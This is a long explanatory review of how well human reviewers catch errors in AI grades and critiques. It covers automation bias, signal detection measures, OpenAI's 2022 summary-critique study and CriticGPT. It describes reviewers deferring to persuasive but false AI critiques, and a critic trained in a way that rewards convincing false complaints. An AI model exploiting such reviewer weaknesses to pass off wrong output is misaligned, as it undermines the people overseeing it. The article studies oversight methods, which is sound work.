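# How well people catch errors in AI grades and critiques, itemized and holistic

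## What a reviewer of an AI grade does and how errors are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade exam answers, essays, computer code, translations and the output of other language models. An AI grade is a model's judgment of the quality of a piece of work. A holistic grade gives one overall score or verdict. An itemized grade gives a verdict on each criterion or a comment on each flaw, such as a bug or a mistranslation. A critique is a written list of alleged flaws. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides itemized grading into analytic grading, which scores several dimensions separately, and atomic grading, which reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

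A reviewer checks an AI grade and may change it. AI grades are often wrong. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six commercial models, since superseded, mark 28 students' answers to a discrete mathematics exam. Even the closest model missed the human total by 8 points on average, and no model's totals correlated with the human totals above 0.58. Models also differ in harshness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1000-point scale, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores.

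The European Union's AI Act gives another reason to check. It provides for human oversight and requires the overseer to stay alert to the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong.

AI developers have their own reason, which is that they train models on human ratings of the models' output, and some of that output is too long or too difficult for a rater to judge unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but a second model could point to a few faulty lines for the lawyers to judge. The paper also notes that a rater may be unable to tell whether the critique is accurate, and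 may simply defer to a persuasive one.

### One answer, graded two ways

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short answers to science questions so that every criterion had a known correct verdict, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, grade them against ten-item checklists. One answer explains how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. It mentions the closed loop of coils and the heat that the cold refrigerant picks up at the evaporator, but it leaves out the compressor and the expansion valve and gets evaporation backwards. Five of the ten checklist items, in shortened wording, show the difference in form.

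| Criterion | AI verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The refrigerant flows around a closed loop | met | met |
| A compressor raises its pressure and temperature | not met | not met |
| An expansion valve lowers its pressure | met | not met |
| The cold refrigerant takes up heat at the evaporator | met | met |
| The heat it takes up turns it back into vapor | not met | not met |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

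The same judgment given as a holistic grade would be "3 out of 5". A reviewer who sees only the 3 has to decide whether the whole answer deserves it, and can easily overlook the difference between a 3 and a 2. A reviewer who has the list can check its five claims against the six-sentence answer, and will find that one is false by looking for a valve.

Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. Had the model wrongly marked the evaporator item "not met" as well, the total would have come to 2, which is correct, with two of the five verdicts wrong. (A real holistic grade need not be a sum at all. A model can produce the number directly, and then there is no list behind it to recover.)

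### Flaws in the work and errors in the grade

"Reviewing" covers two jobs, and studies often mix them. In the first, a reviewer looks for flaws in the work with the help of an AI critique, and the experiment counts the flaws found. OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, are an example. In the second, a reviewer looks for errors in the AI grade itself, and the experiment counts the errors corrected. A grading error is either a real flaw that the AI missed or a hallucinated flaw, which is one that the AI alleged but that does not exist.

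The number of flaws a reviewer reports can differ widely from the number of grading errors they catch. Suppose a program has ten bugs, and an AI critique lists eight of them plus two that don't exist. The critique contains four grading errors, the two bugs it missed and the two it hallucinated. A reviewer who approves it without reading it is credited with 80% of the flaws but has caught none of the grading errors. A reviewer who tests every comment, removes the two false ones and looks no further also ends with 80% of the flaws, but has caught half of the grading errors. Someone who works alone and finds six of the ten bugs scores lower than both on flaws found. So if people find more flaws with AI help than without it, that isn't by itself evidence that they supervised the AI.

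### The four outcomes

For a single verdict, the AI is right or wrong and the reviewer accepts or changes it.

| | Reviewer changes the verdict | Reviewer accepts the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict is wrong | hit | miss (over-reliance) |
| AI verdict is right | false alarm | correct acceptance |

The detection rate for grading errors is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong verdicts. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right verdicts. When most verdicts are right, a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can still introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose an AI returns 200 yes-or-no verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer changes 14 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 180 right ones. The detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, but the reviewed grades contain 24 wrong verdicts (6 missed and 18 introduced), up from 20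 before the review.

The same act can be classified differently depending on what the experiment counts. A reviewer who accepts a hallucinated flaw in an AI grade has missed an error if the experiment counts grading errors, but has raised a false alarm if it counts flaws in the work, because the reviewer has marked sound work as faulty. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it covers.

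Some grades and critiques don't fit the table well. When a grade is a score on a scale, researchers must decide how many points off it must be to count as wrong, and a reviewer can change a wrong score to another wrong score. For free-form critiques, the false-alarm rate has no natural denominator, because nobody can list every criticism that the AI rightly did not make. Researchers can instead count false comments per piece of work.

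Calculating any of these rates also requires knowing what the actual errors are. Experimenters often plant errors themselves so that they know what there is to find. Naturally occurring errors are harder to identify. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians put the error rate at 6.2% and an automated checker put it at 24.4% for the same notes.

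### Searching for what the AI missed, checking what it alleged

A hallucinated flaw appears in the critique as a claim the reviewer can check. If the claim is that line 40 of a program divides by zero, the reviewer looks at line 40. Flaws the AI missed aren't in the critique, so to catch one the reviewer must search the whole work, much as they would without the AI.

A checklist partly changes this. When the AI wrongly marks the expansion valve "met", it misses a flaw, but it also makes a specific claim about a specific line, which the reviewer can test. Only flaws that no criterion covers still require an open search. A list of verdicts and a list of comments are both itemized grades, but they give the reviewer very different chances of catching what the AI overlooked.

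The clearest measurements of this difference come from experiments with models as reviewers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) used 240 answer keys and either added two wrong entries to a key or removed two right ones. Three models of increasing size caught between 71% and 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the removed entries. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five needless additions for every key that had nothing wrong with it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives the likely reason: reviewers can question only the candidates they can name, so they have to draw up the full list themselves to confirm that nothing is missing. It also mentions a mental-health study with results in the opposite direction, though on a different task and with a different measure.

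People can both miss errors that software fails to flag and act on its false alarms. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe from a list of medicines in each of nine invented cases. Every list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Without software alerts, the students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases, and correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. When the software instead flagged a safe medicine and failed to flag the dangerous one, the students missed the danger 77.8% of the time. They also withheld the safe medicine 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

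Researchers use the term "automation bias" for people's use of an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A user makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because no alert appeared, and a commission error by following an alert that is wrong. A reviewer of an AI grade may make an omission error when the AI misses a flaw, and a commission error when it hallucinates one.

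The prescribing result shows that people can accept a false claim even when it is easy to check. The students had a drug reference a click away, and the experimenters had told them to double-check every alert against it, but most still followed the false one. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, as Lyell and colleagues point out, because in some earlier experiments people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

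A false claim may also make the search worse by drawing attention away from the real problem. Lyell's cases paired each missing alert with a false one, so they cannot separate the two effects. Experiments on mammograms come closer to doing so. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people with no medical background to look for growths in images on which red boxes marked suspicious areas. Earlier work of this kind had found that people missed more cancers with a misplaced box than with no computer aid. When half of the images contained a growth, a strong warning that the boxes could be wrong reduced both misses and false alarms. When only one image in ten did, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. The warning can help people dismiss a misplaced box, but they still have to find the cancer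 themselves.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A reviewer who changed every verdict would catch every error, so the detection rate alone favors reviewers who object indiscriminately. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, deals with this by splitting performance into two quantities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI output.

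The theory starts from a simple picture. Each verdict strikes the reviewer as more or less doubtful. Wrong verdicts seem more doubtful on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves whose centers lie some distance apart. That distance, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d'. It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong verdicts from right ones. The criterion, written c, is the level of doubt at which the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

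d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For the reviewer with 70% hits and 10% false alarms, Z(0.70) is about 0.52 and Z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d' is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

A second reviewer, with 90% hits and 30% false alarms, has the same sensitivity of 1.81, but c is −0.38. This reviewer tells wrong verdicts from right ones equally well but objects more readily. If half of the AI's verdicts are wrong, both reviewers have an accuracy of 80%. If only 5% are wrong, the first reviewer judges 89% correctly and the second 71%. Which reviewer an organization should want depends on how often the AI errs and how harmful a missed error is compared with a false objection.

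Experiments do find shifts in the criterion that accuracy conceals. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, some of them with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. In all three designs in which the AI recommended an answer, the criterion fell, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with people who had no AI. Sensitivity and overall accuracy showed no reliable difference. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. (The "signal" here was the theme, so a lower criterion meant readiness to say that the theme was present, not readiness to contradict the AI.)

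AI reviewers can shift in the same way without their detection rate revealing it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models audit restaurant recommendations, and varied how much detail the models saw about how the assistant had reached them. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no account of the assistant's process, and 96% when it saw the longest one.

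### Ten criteria, one report

Small error rates add up over a list of criteria. Suppose an AI grading report gives yes-or-no verdicts on ten criteria, and each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so about 40% of reports contain at least one wrong verdict. The average report contains 0.5 wrong verdicts. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the average falls to 0.25, and about 22% of reports still contain at least one.

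That assumes the reviewer never changes a right verdict to a wrong one. The average report also contains 9.5 right verdicts, and a false-alarm rate of only 2.6% on those would add back the quarter of an error that the review removed.

The 5% is realistic for easy material. Zhu's model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise when leading models verified single criteria on harder tasks. Assuming that errors are independent is unrealistic, because the number of errors per answer would then have a variance of 0.47 at the rates Zhu measured, and the actual variance was 0.72. Three of the thirteen questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25. When errors cluster like this, more reports have no errors than the simple calculation predicts, and the faulty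 ones have more errors each.

One cause of correlated errors is the halo effect, a term from educational testing. A general impression of the work influences the verdict on each part. Sunkavalli found this effect in sub-scores that a model produced in a single call, and found that using a separate call for each dimension halved it. A badly worded criterion also tends to fail on many answers. Adding AI graders helps less than one would hope because they fail on the same items. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the entire set on average.

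The bunching of errors partly helps a human reviewer, who can learn which lines tend to go wrong and concentrate on those. The direction of the errors also helps. Zhu's model accepted 10.4% of the elements absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Nearly all of its errors were missed flaws, so a reviewer short of time could reasonably have rechecked only the "met" verdicts.

### The case for each form

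An itemized grade gives the reviewer specific claims to check against the work, and an error on one item takes one correction. The software framework in *Autorubric* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It uses a separate model call for each criterion and requires a reason with every verdict, so that people can inspect it. *Autorubric* also warns that these reasons are rationalizations after the fact and do not replace human review.

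Scores can also fail to reflect the findings behind them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor of research packages correctly flagged one type of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the matching score as far as its rubric required. A reviewer who saw only the score would not have known that the auditor had found a critical flaw.

The argument for a single score is that the reviewer judges the work as a whole. Lists have gaps, and explicit criteria allow a judge to ignore whatever they leave out, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey of grading criteria. A poor list can be worse than none. In one test they report, carelessly generated criteria lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%. Somebody who reads an essay from start to finish and then asks whether it deserves a 7 may notice a flaw that no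 criterion mentions. But a 7 gives the reviewer no specific claim to refute, and agreeing with it doesn't show that the reviewer read the essay closely, or at all.

No published experiment appears to have given comparable reviewers the same AI grades in both itemized and holistic form. Any comparison of how many errors reviewers miss in each form therefore has to rely on studies that also differ in their tasks, reviewers and models.

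## Summary critiques: the 2022 OpenAI experiment

OpenAI ran the first substantial test of whether AI critiques help people find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries and showed the critiques to labelers, who were contractors paid by the hour (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Several earlier experiments had used people in place of the models, with mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues call the work "pioneering" in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Its successor is CriticGPT, a code critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

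The 2022 model learned to criticize summaries only by imitating about 15,000 critiques written by people. It has long been superseded, and OpenAI's frontier model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. A current model would presumably write better critiques, but the experiment's findings about the labelers are less outdated.

### Six conditions

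Each summary covered one topic from a longer text, such as the setting of a short story or the duties of a government office. In one example, the model's summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and a fair critique was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. The texts in the main experiment were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long.

The team used three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote an honest one and a deliberately misleading one. The misleading summary had a flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot, and the labeler recorded the intended flaw. Two other labelers then critiqued each summary, one alone and one with AI help, which makes six conditions. None of these six people had seen the text before.

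Labelers had to list as many different critiques as they could think of, grade each one from minor to critical, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. There was no time limit. Labelers with help also saw up to eight critiques from the model, along with its estimate of how likely a person was to find each one helpful. They could click a critique to copy it into their form and edit it there. The researchers made the model produce critiques even when a summary was perfect, so labelers with help always saw a list of alleged flaws.

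### What the labelers found

With help, labelers listed about 50% more critiques. They found at least one flaw in 54% of model-written summaries without help and 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

The drop in ratings may only reflect that labelers found flaws in more summaries when they had help, rather than being separate evidence that help made them stricter. When the team collected its training data, a labeler had to name a flaw before giving any rating below 7. The published samples suggest that the same rule applied here. If it did, anyone who found no flaw had to give a 7, and summaries with a reported flaw averaged about 4.4 without help and 4.3 with it (calculated from the paper's figures). Help would then have increased the number of summaries with a reported flaw but hardly changed how severely labelers rated them.

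Nobody knows how many of the model-written summaries were flawed, so the rise from 54% to 78% could include false criticism. The published samples include both valid and debatable critiques. One honest summary described a man looking for his coworker at "the court". The labeler working alone gave it 7 out of 7, while the labeler with help adopted a critique that correctly pointed out that the two men work at a golf course. Another honest summary explained in one sentence that asynchronous programming is a way of running several tasks at once. The labeler working alone gave it a 7, while the labeler with help, who had adopted a critique asking for a fuller definition, gave it a 5. Whether the brief definition is a flaw depends on how much detail a short answer should have.

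The misleading summaries allow a better test, because the labeler who wrote each one could check whether other labelers had found the intended flaw. The other labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is about 2.5 times its own standard error if the two groups are independent. Saunders and colleagues describe the gain as 50%, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of about 67%. In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team called this the cleanest evaluation in the paper.

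Even with help, labelers missed the intended flaw more often than they found it. Saunders and colleagues don't report how often the eight suggestions included that flaw, so the misses could reflect poor checking by labelers or poor critiques from the model. If the suggestions included the flaw in nine cases out of ten, labelers passed over about half of the correct critiques. If they included it in only a third, labelers adopted nearly every correct critique and found the flaw themselves in some other cases. OpenAI released both the suggestions and the intended flaws, so someone could calculate how often they matched.

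In one published sample, a misleading summary stated that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crimes by "judges and ministry staff", where the honest version said it was the police service and ministry staff who prevent crimes. The labeler working alone listed two omissions but missed this error, while the labeler with help adopted a critique describing it. In another sample, the misleading summary listed some duties of the Isle of Man Treasury but left out that there were almost 50 in all. Both labelers missed the omission. The one with help instead adopted a dubious critique that the summary confused the Treasury with its customs division, although the model had given that critique a helpfulness score of 0.04 out of 1. The team drew these samples at random, but only from cases in which every labeler with help had adopted at least one critique, so they can't show how common either outcome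 was.

### Adopting instead of writing

Labelers were selective about which critiques they adopted but seldom changed the wording of those they took. They edited only 15.3% of adopted critiques. In an earlier round that offered eight critiques per summary, they ended up with an average of 1.31, including any they wrote themselves.

The model's critiques also seem to have replaced some of the labelers' own work. Saunders and colleagues report that assisted labelers adopted about as many model critiques as unassisted labelers found alone. If the total was 50% higher with assistance, then assisted labelers wrote only about half as many critiques themselves as unassisted labelers did. Some of this is harmless, since labelers don't need to write up a flaw that is already on the list. But a labeler with a list may also search less for flaws that the model missed, and the experiment can't separate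 these two effects.

The time spent hardly changed. The earlier round gives the clearest figures:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Critiques per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

In the main experiment, labelers with help took slightly longer because they listed more critiques, and each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work. The Alignment Forum post describes the control for time as not fully satisfying. Labelers decided for themselves when to stop, so the experiment doesn't show what labelers without help would have found if told to keep looking.

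### The false criticisms behind a stable percentage

A list of eight alleged flaws could raise the number of critiques because labelers accept false ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge whether each critique was valid. The writers accepted 71% of the critiques from labelers with help and 73% of those from labelers without it. The team concludes that the valid share did not fall appreciably and that the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

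If the valid share stays the same while the number of critiques grows, the number of invalid critiques must grow too. The paper doesn't report that number, but its figures imply it. Without help, 0.62 valid critiques at a share of 73% means about 0.85 critiques in all, of which about 0.23 are invalid. With help, 0.96 valid critiques at 71% means about 1.35 in all, of which about 0.39 are invalid.

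| Critiques per misleading summary | Alone | With help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (reported) | 0.62 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| Invalid (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 |
| Total (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.35 | +0.50 |

About a third of the additional critiques were therefore invalid, and the number of invalid critiques per summary rose by about 70%. These are rough estimates, because the valid counts have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.09, and the paper gives none for the percentages.

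How much the extra false critiques matter depends on how the critiques are used. If a second person checks each one before anybody acts on it, 0.34 more true critiques per summary are well worth 0.16 more false ones. If each critique lowers a grade or becomes an instruction to rewrite, the false ones do damage, and the steady 71% doesn't show that their number has increased.

The share of labelers' critiques that were valid held steady while the number of critiques grew by more than half. If the suggestions had only made labelers readier to object, labelers would have written down weaker suspicions, and a smaller share of those would probably have been valid. The steady share therefore suggests that the suggestions helped labelers tell flawed passages from sound ones, in addition to any greater readiness to object. The experiment can't measure the two effects separately, because free-form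 critiques have no proper false-alarm rate.

Most of the additional valid critiques apparently concerned flaws the summary's writer already had in mind. The number of critiques that were both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary (standard errors 0.05 and 0.06), a difference compatible with no change.

### How far to trust the check

The validity check covered only misleading summaries, which were flawed by design. The experiment had no matching set of summaries known to be sound, so it can't show how often the model would have led labelers to criticize good work. OpenAI nevertheless made the 50% figure its headline result. That figure comes from model-written summaries, where the team counted labelers' critiques without a similar validity check. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes it as 50% more "flaws", and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment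 research* cites it in support of the company's plans.

The judges are also a weak point, because each assessed critiques of a misleading summary they had written themselves. They knew the text and the planted flaw well, but they may have been strict about objections they had not planned for, or generous because they knew the summary was bad. They rejected more than a quarter of the critiques that people had written without help, so much of what the calculation counts as "invalid" may be ordinary disagreement.

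Labelers often disagreed like this. When they compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. This is a problem for the approach, which assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the work. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may be impossible to tell from a good critique of a poor one.

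The instructions probably raised the counts of both true and false critiques. Labelers had to aim for every possible critique, which gave them a reason to adopt doubtful ones. Critiques they classed as minor increased the most, though major and critical ones also increased. A teacher or editor who wants only the important faults would use the same eight suggestions differently and might gain less from them.

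The task was also easy. By OpenAI's account, people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, which leaves little for a critic to add. The critic had learned from the same pool of labelers, so it mostly pointed out things that a more careful labeler would have noticed. Recchia and colleagues similarly object that harder problems have subtler flaws and a wider range of possible errors. They also object that much such research checks only whether people reach the right verdict, not whether they find the real fault. The planted flaws in the 2022 experiment do address that second objection.

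### Critiques and the overall verdict

Finding more flaws does not always lead to a better overall judgment. One misleading summary in the published samples said that soldiers had come for a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. The labeler with help adopted the correct critique and marked the error critical, but still rated the summary 7 out of 7, which may have been a slip.

Besides writing critiques, the model could estimate the probability that a summary had any flaw. Saunders and colleagues gave it pairs of honest and misleading summaries and tried to pick out the honest one, using either this overall estimate or the score of the model's most convincing critique. The overall estimate did better, no matter how many critiques they sampled. The model could evidently detect some bad summaries without being able to say what was wrong with them, possibly from cues such as a particular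 labeler's style. The labelers in the main experiment saw only the critiques and their scores, so nobody tested whether the overall estimate would have helped them.

The team originally wanted to measure overall judgment directly. In its first experiments, labelers compared answers with and without critiques, and the team treated the majority view of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques made the comparisons faster. Human-written critiques also produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but the gain from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance. Labelers rated the model's critiques as helpful less often than human ones, so a better critic might have produced a clear result. A clear result with this model would have required far more labeling, and the team switched to counting critiques.

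## CriticGPT: contractors reviewing code with a ready-made critique

CriticGPT, OpenAI's next critic, was a GPT-4-generation model that pointed out bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported how well contractors reviewed such programs with and without its help. Labelers in the 2022 experiment had picked suggestions from a list, but contractors using CriticGPT got a form with its critique already filled in and had to delete whatever they thought was wrong. Newer models have long since overtaken both critics.

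In one published sample, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT objected that this is insecure, which is correct because a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading and that its error messages could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the last two issues. A reviewer who submits the critique unchanged reports a real security hole along with two complaints that are nitpicks at best.

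### Training on planted bugs

The researchers collected real ChatGPT requests and answers, keeping only answers that were at least half Python code. Contractors then inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran an existing AI critic on the edited code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for the researchers and the AI critics to find.

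Next, the contractor who had planted the bug compared four critiques of the program, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors used scales from 1 to 7 to rate whether each critique named the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, and how good it was overall. The researchers used the overall ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how a contractor would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings. The training data included about 7,300 programs with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones, judging by the total and average lengths in the paper's appendix.

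Planting bugs makes critiques easier to rate. A contractor reviewing an unfamiliar program may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is justified, or what a critique has left out. A contractor who has just planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed less about critiques of code without planted bugs, and critics trained on such code alone did far worse in automated tests.

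However, the contractor can use the known bug to check only one of a critique's comments. If the critique contains three other complaints, the contractor has to judge those without an answer key, and the training will reward any false complaint the contractor finds convincing.

### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim, because small error rates add up over a list of comments as they do over a list of criteria.

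To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs while CriticGPT writes. Every comment in a critique starts with a quotation from the code. The search inserts the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the model to choose a passage and comment on it. The model writes four versions, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a further quotation onto each of these and has the model write four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques. After the opening round there are three rounds of this kind, so the number of critiques to rank is

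4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

that is, 4 from the opening round and 8 from each of the other three. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favors longer critiques. Suppose a critique that quotes two passages has a reward score of 1.0, and one that quotes five has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four passages as their standard version.

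Changing the bonus is much like moving the criterion in signal detection theory. The critic objects more readily, but it doesn't get better at telling bugs from sound code. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training, because training a separate model on the critiques from each setting was too expensive. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI later chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more bugs in the code reviewer it deployed. They add that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

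### The test with contractors

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline a task, and did so in 4% of cases. Writing a critique took them a median of about 50 minutes, roughly eight times as long as labelers had spent on a summary in 2022. McAleese and colleagues don't report a separate time for reviews with a pre-filled critique, so it is unclear whether having one made reviewing faster or slower.

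Contractors given a pre-filled critique often kept some of the model's comments unchanged and deleted others. They less often edited the wording or added their own comments.

Because the critique was pre-filled, a contractor who ignored it submitted the model's work unchanged, whereas a labeler who ignored the suggestions in 2022 adopted none of them. The frequent deletions suggest that many contractors did read the comments.

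Other contractors from the same pool then judged the critiques. They saw four at a time, didn't know who or what had written them, and never rated their own. They used the same rating form as in training and could see a description of a known bug. The researchers ran the comparison on two sets of programs, one with planted bugs and one with natural errors. The natural errors were in answers that an earlier contractor had rated low while pointing out a clear problem.

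### Bugs caught and bugs invented, by reviewer

The paper's charts of these results have bars but no printed values, so the table gives only the order.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted bugs caught | CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more than unaided contractors |
| Comprehensive critiques | Contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more than unaided contractors, but no more than CriticGPT alone |
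| Critiques with a nitpick or hallucinated bug | Unaided contractors wrote the fewest, followed by contractors with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone and ChatGPT |

A critique counts as comprehensive here if it omits no clear and severe problem. The models caught around three quarters of the planted bugs, judging by an appendix chart that compares five critics on an axis marked at 70% and 80%.

Experienced programmers caught fewer bugs in 50 minutes than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues read a number of the human critiques and found three reasons, the most important being that unaided contractors wrote shorter reviews. Contractors also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. A reviewer who stops after reporting one serious bug will miss the second however skilled they are, so part of the gap reflects how much contractors wrote rather than their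 ability to find bugs.

Contractors had selected planted bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for models. But CriticGPT had the advantage of training on thousands of bugs of the same kind. That training can't explain all of the models' lead over the contractors, because ordinary ChatGPT hadn't had it and still beat them.

### Four preference figures

The best-known results are preference rates, which measure how often raters gave one critique a better overall rating than another. Several are close to 60% and easy to mix up.

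| Comparison | Bugs | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model critique over unaided contractor's | planted | more than 80% |
| CriticGPT over unaided contractor | natural | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over unaided contractor | natural | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | natural | 62.7% |

OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), leads with the 60% figure. Its 63% figure is for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, while the 63% in the paper's abstract is for model critiques against human ones.

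The models' lead over people was much larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, probably because every natural bug in the test was one that a contractor had already caught. That set therefore left out errors that people usually overlook, and people did better on it than they would on all of ChatGPT's errors.

The paper reports the 60.4% with a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, about one standard error on each side. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 56% to 65%. The paper also counts a tie as half a win, so raters may have preferred the assisted critique in fewer than 60% of comparisons. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, raters preferred the assisted critique in about 50% and the unaided one in about 30%. However, the real advantage could be larger than 60.4% suggests, because raters often disagreed with each other, and random disagreement pulls a preference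 rate toward 50%.

The table does not directly compare CriticGPT alone with a contractor using CriticGPT, but both did about equally well against unaided contractors. The paper's formula for turning preference rates into ratings implies that raters would choose the model's critique over the assisted contractor's about 53% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a difference given the uncertainty. The overall preferences therefore provide no evidence that human review improved the critique.

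### What the contractors' deletions achieved

The contractors' contribution shows in the false claims. Assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and submitted fewer hallucinated ones.

Deleting comments at random would have removed hallucinations and real bugs at the same rate. Contractors must therefore have deleted false comments at a higher rate than true ones, unless the few comments they added made up for the real bugs they deleted. Lowering the bonus in CriticGPT's search procedure also reduces false claims, but it causes more missed bugs. On natural bugs, assisted contractors achieved a better combination of few false claims and few missed bugs than CriticGPT alone did at any bonus setting.

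Contractors given a CriticGPT critique still failed to remove some hallucinated bugs. Their critiques contained more nitpicks and hallucinations than critiques by unaided contractors, who presumably would not have invented these problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug, but doesn't say how often.

McAleese and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted comments were false, or how many of the false comments contractors deleted, so there is no detection rate for grading errors. The published measure is also coarse, because it counts critiques with at least one hallucinated bug. If a contractor deletes two of three false comments, the critique still counts as hallucinating.

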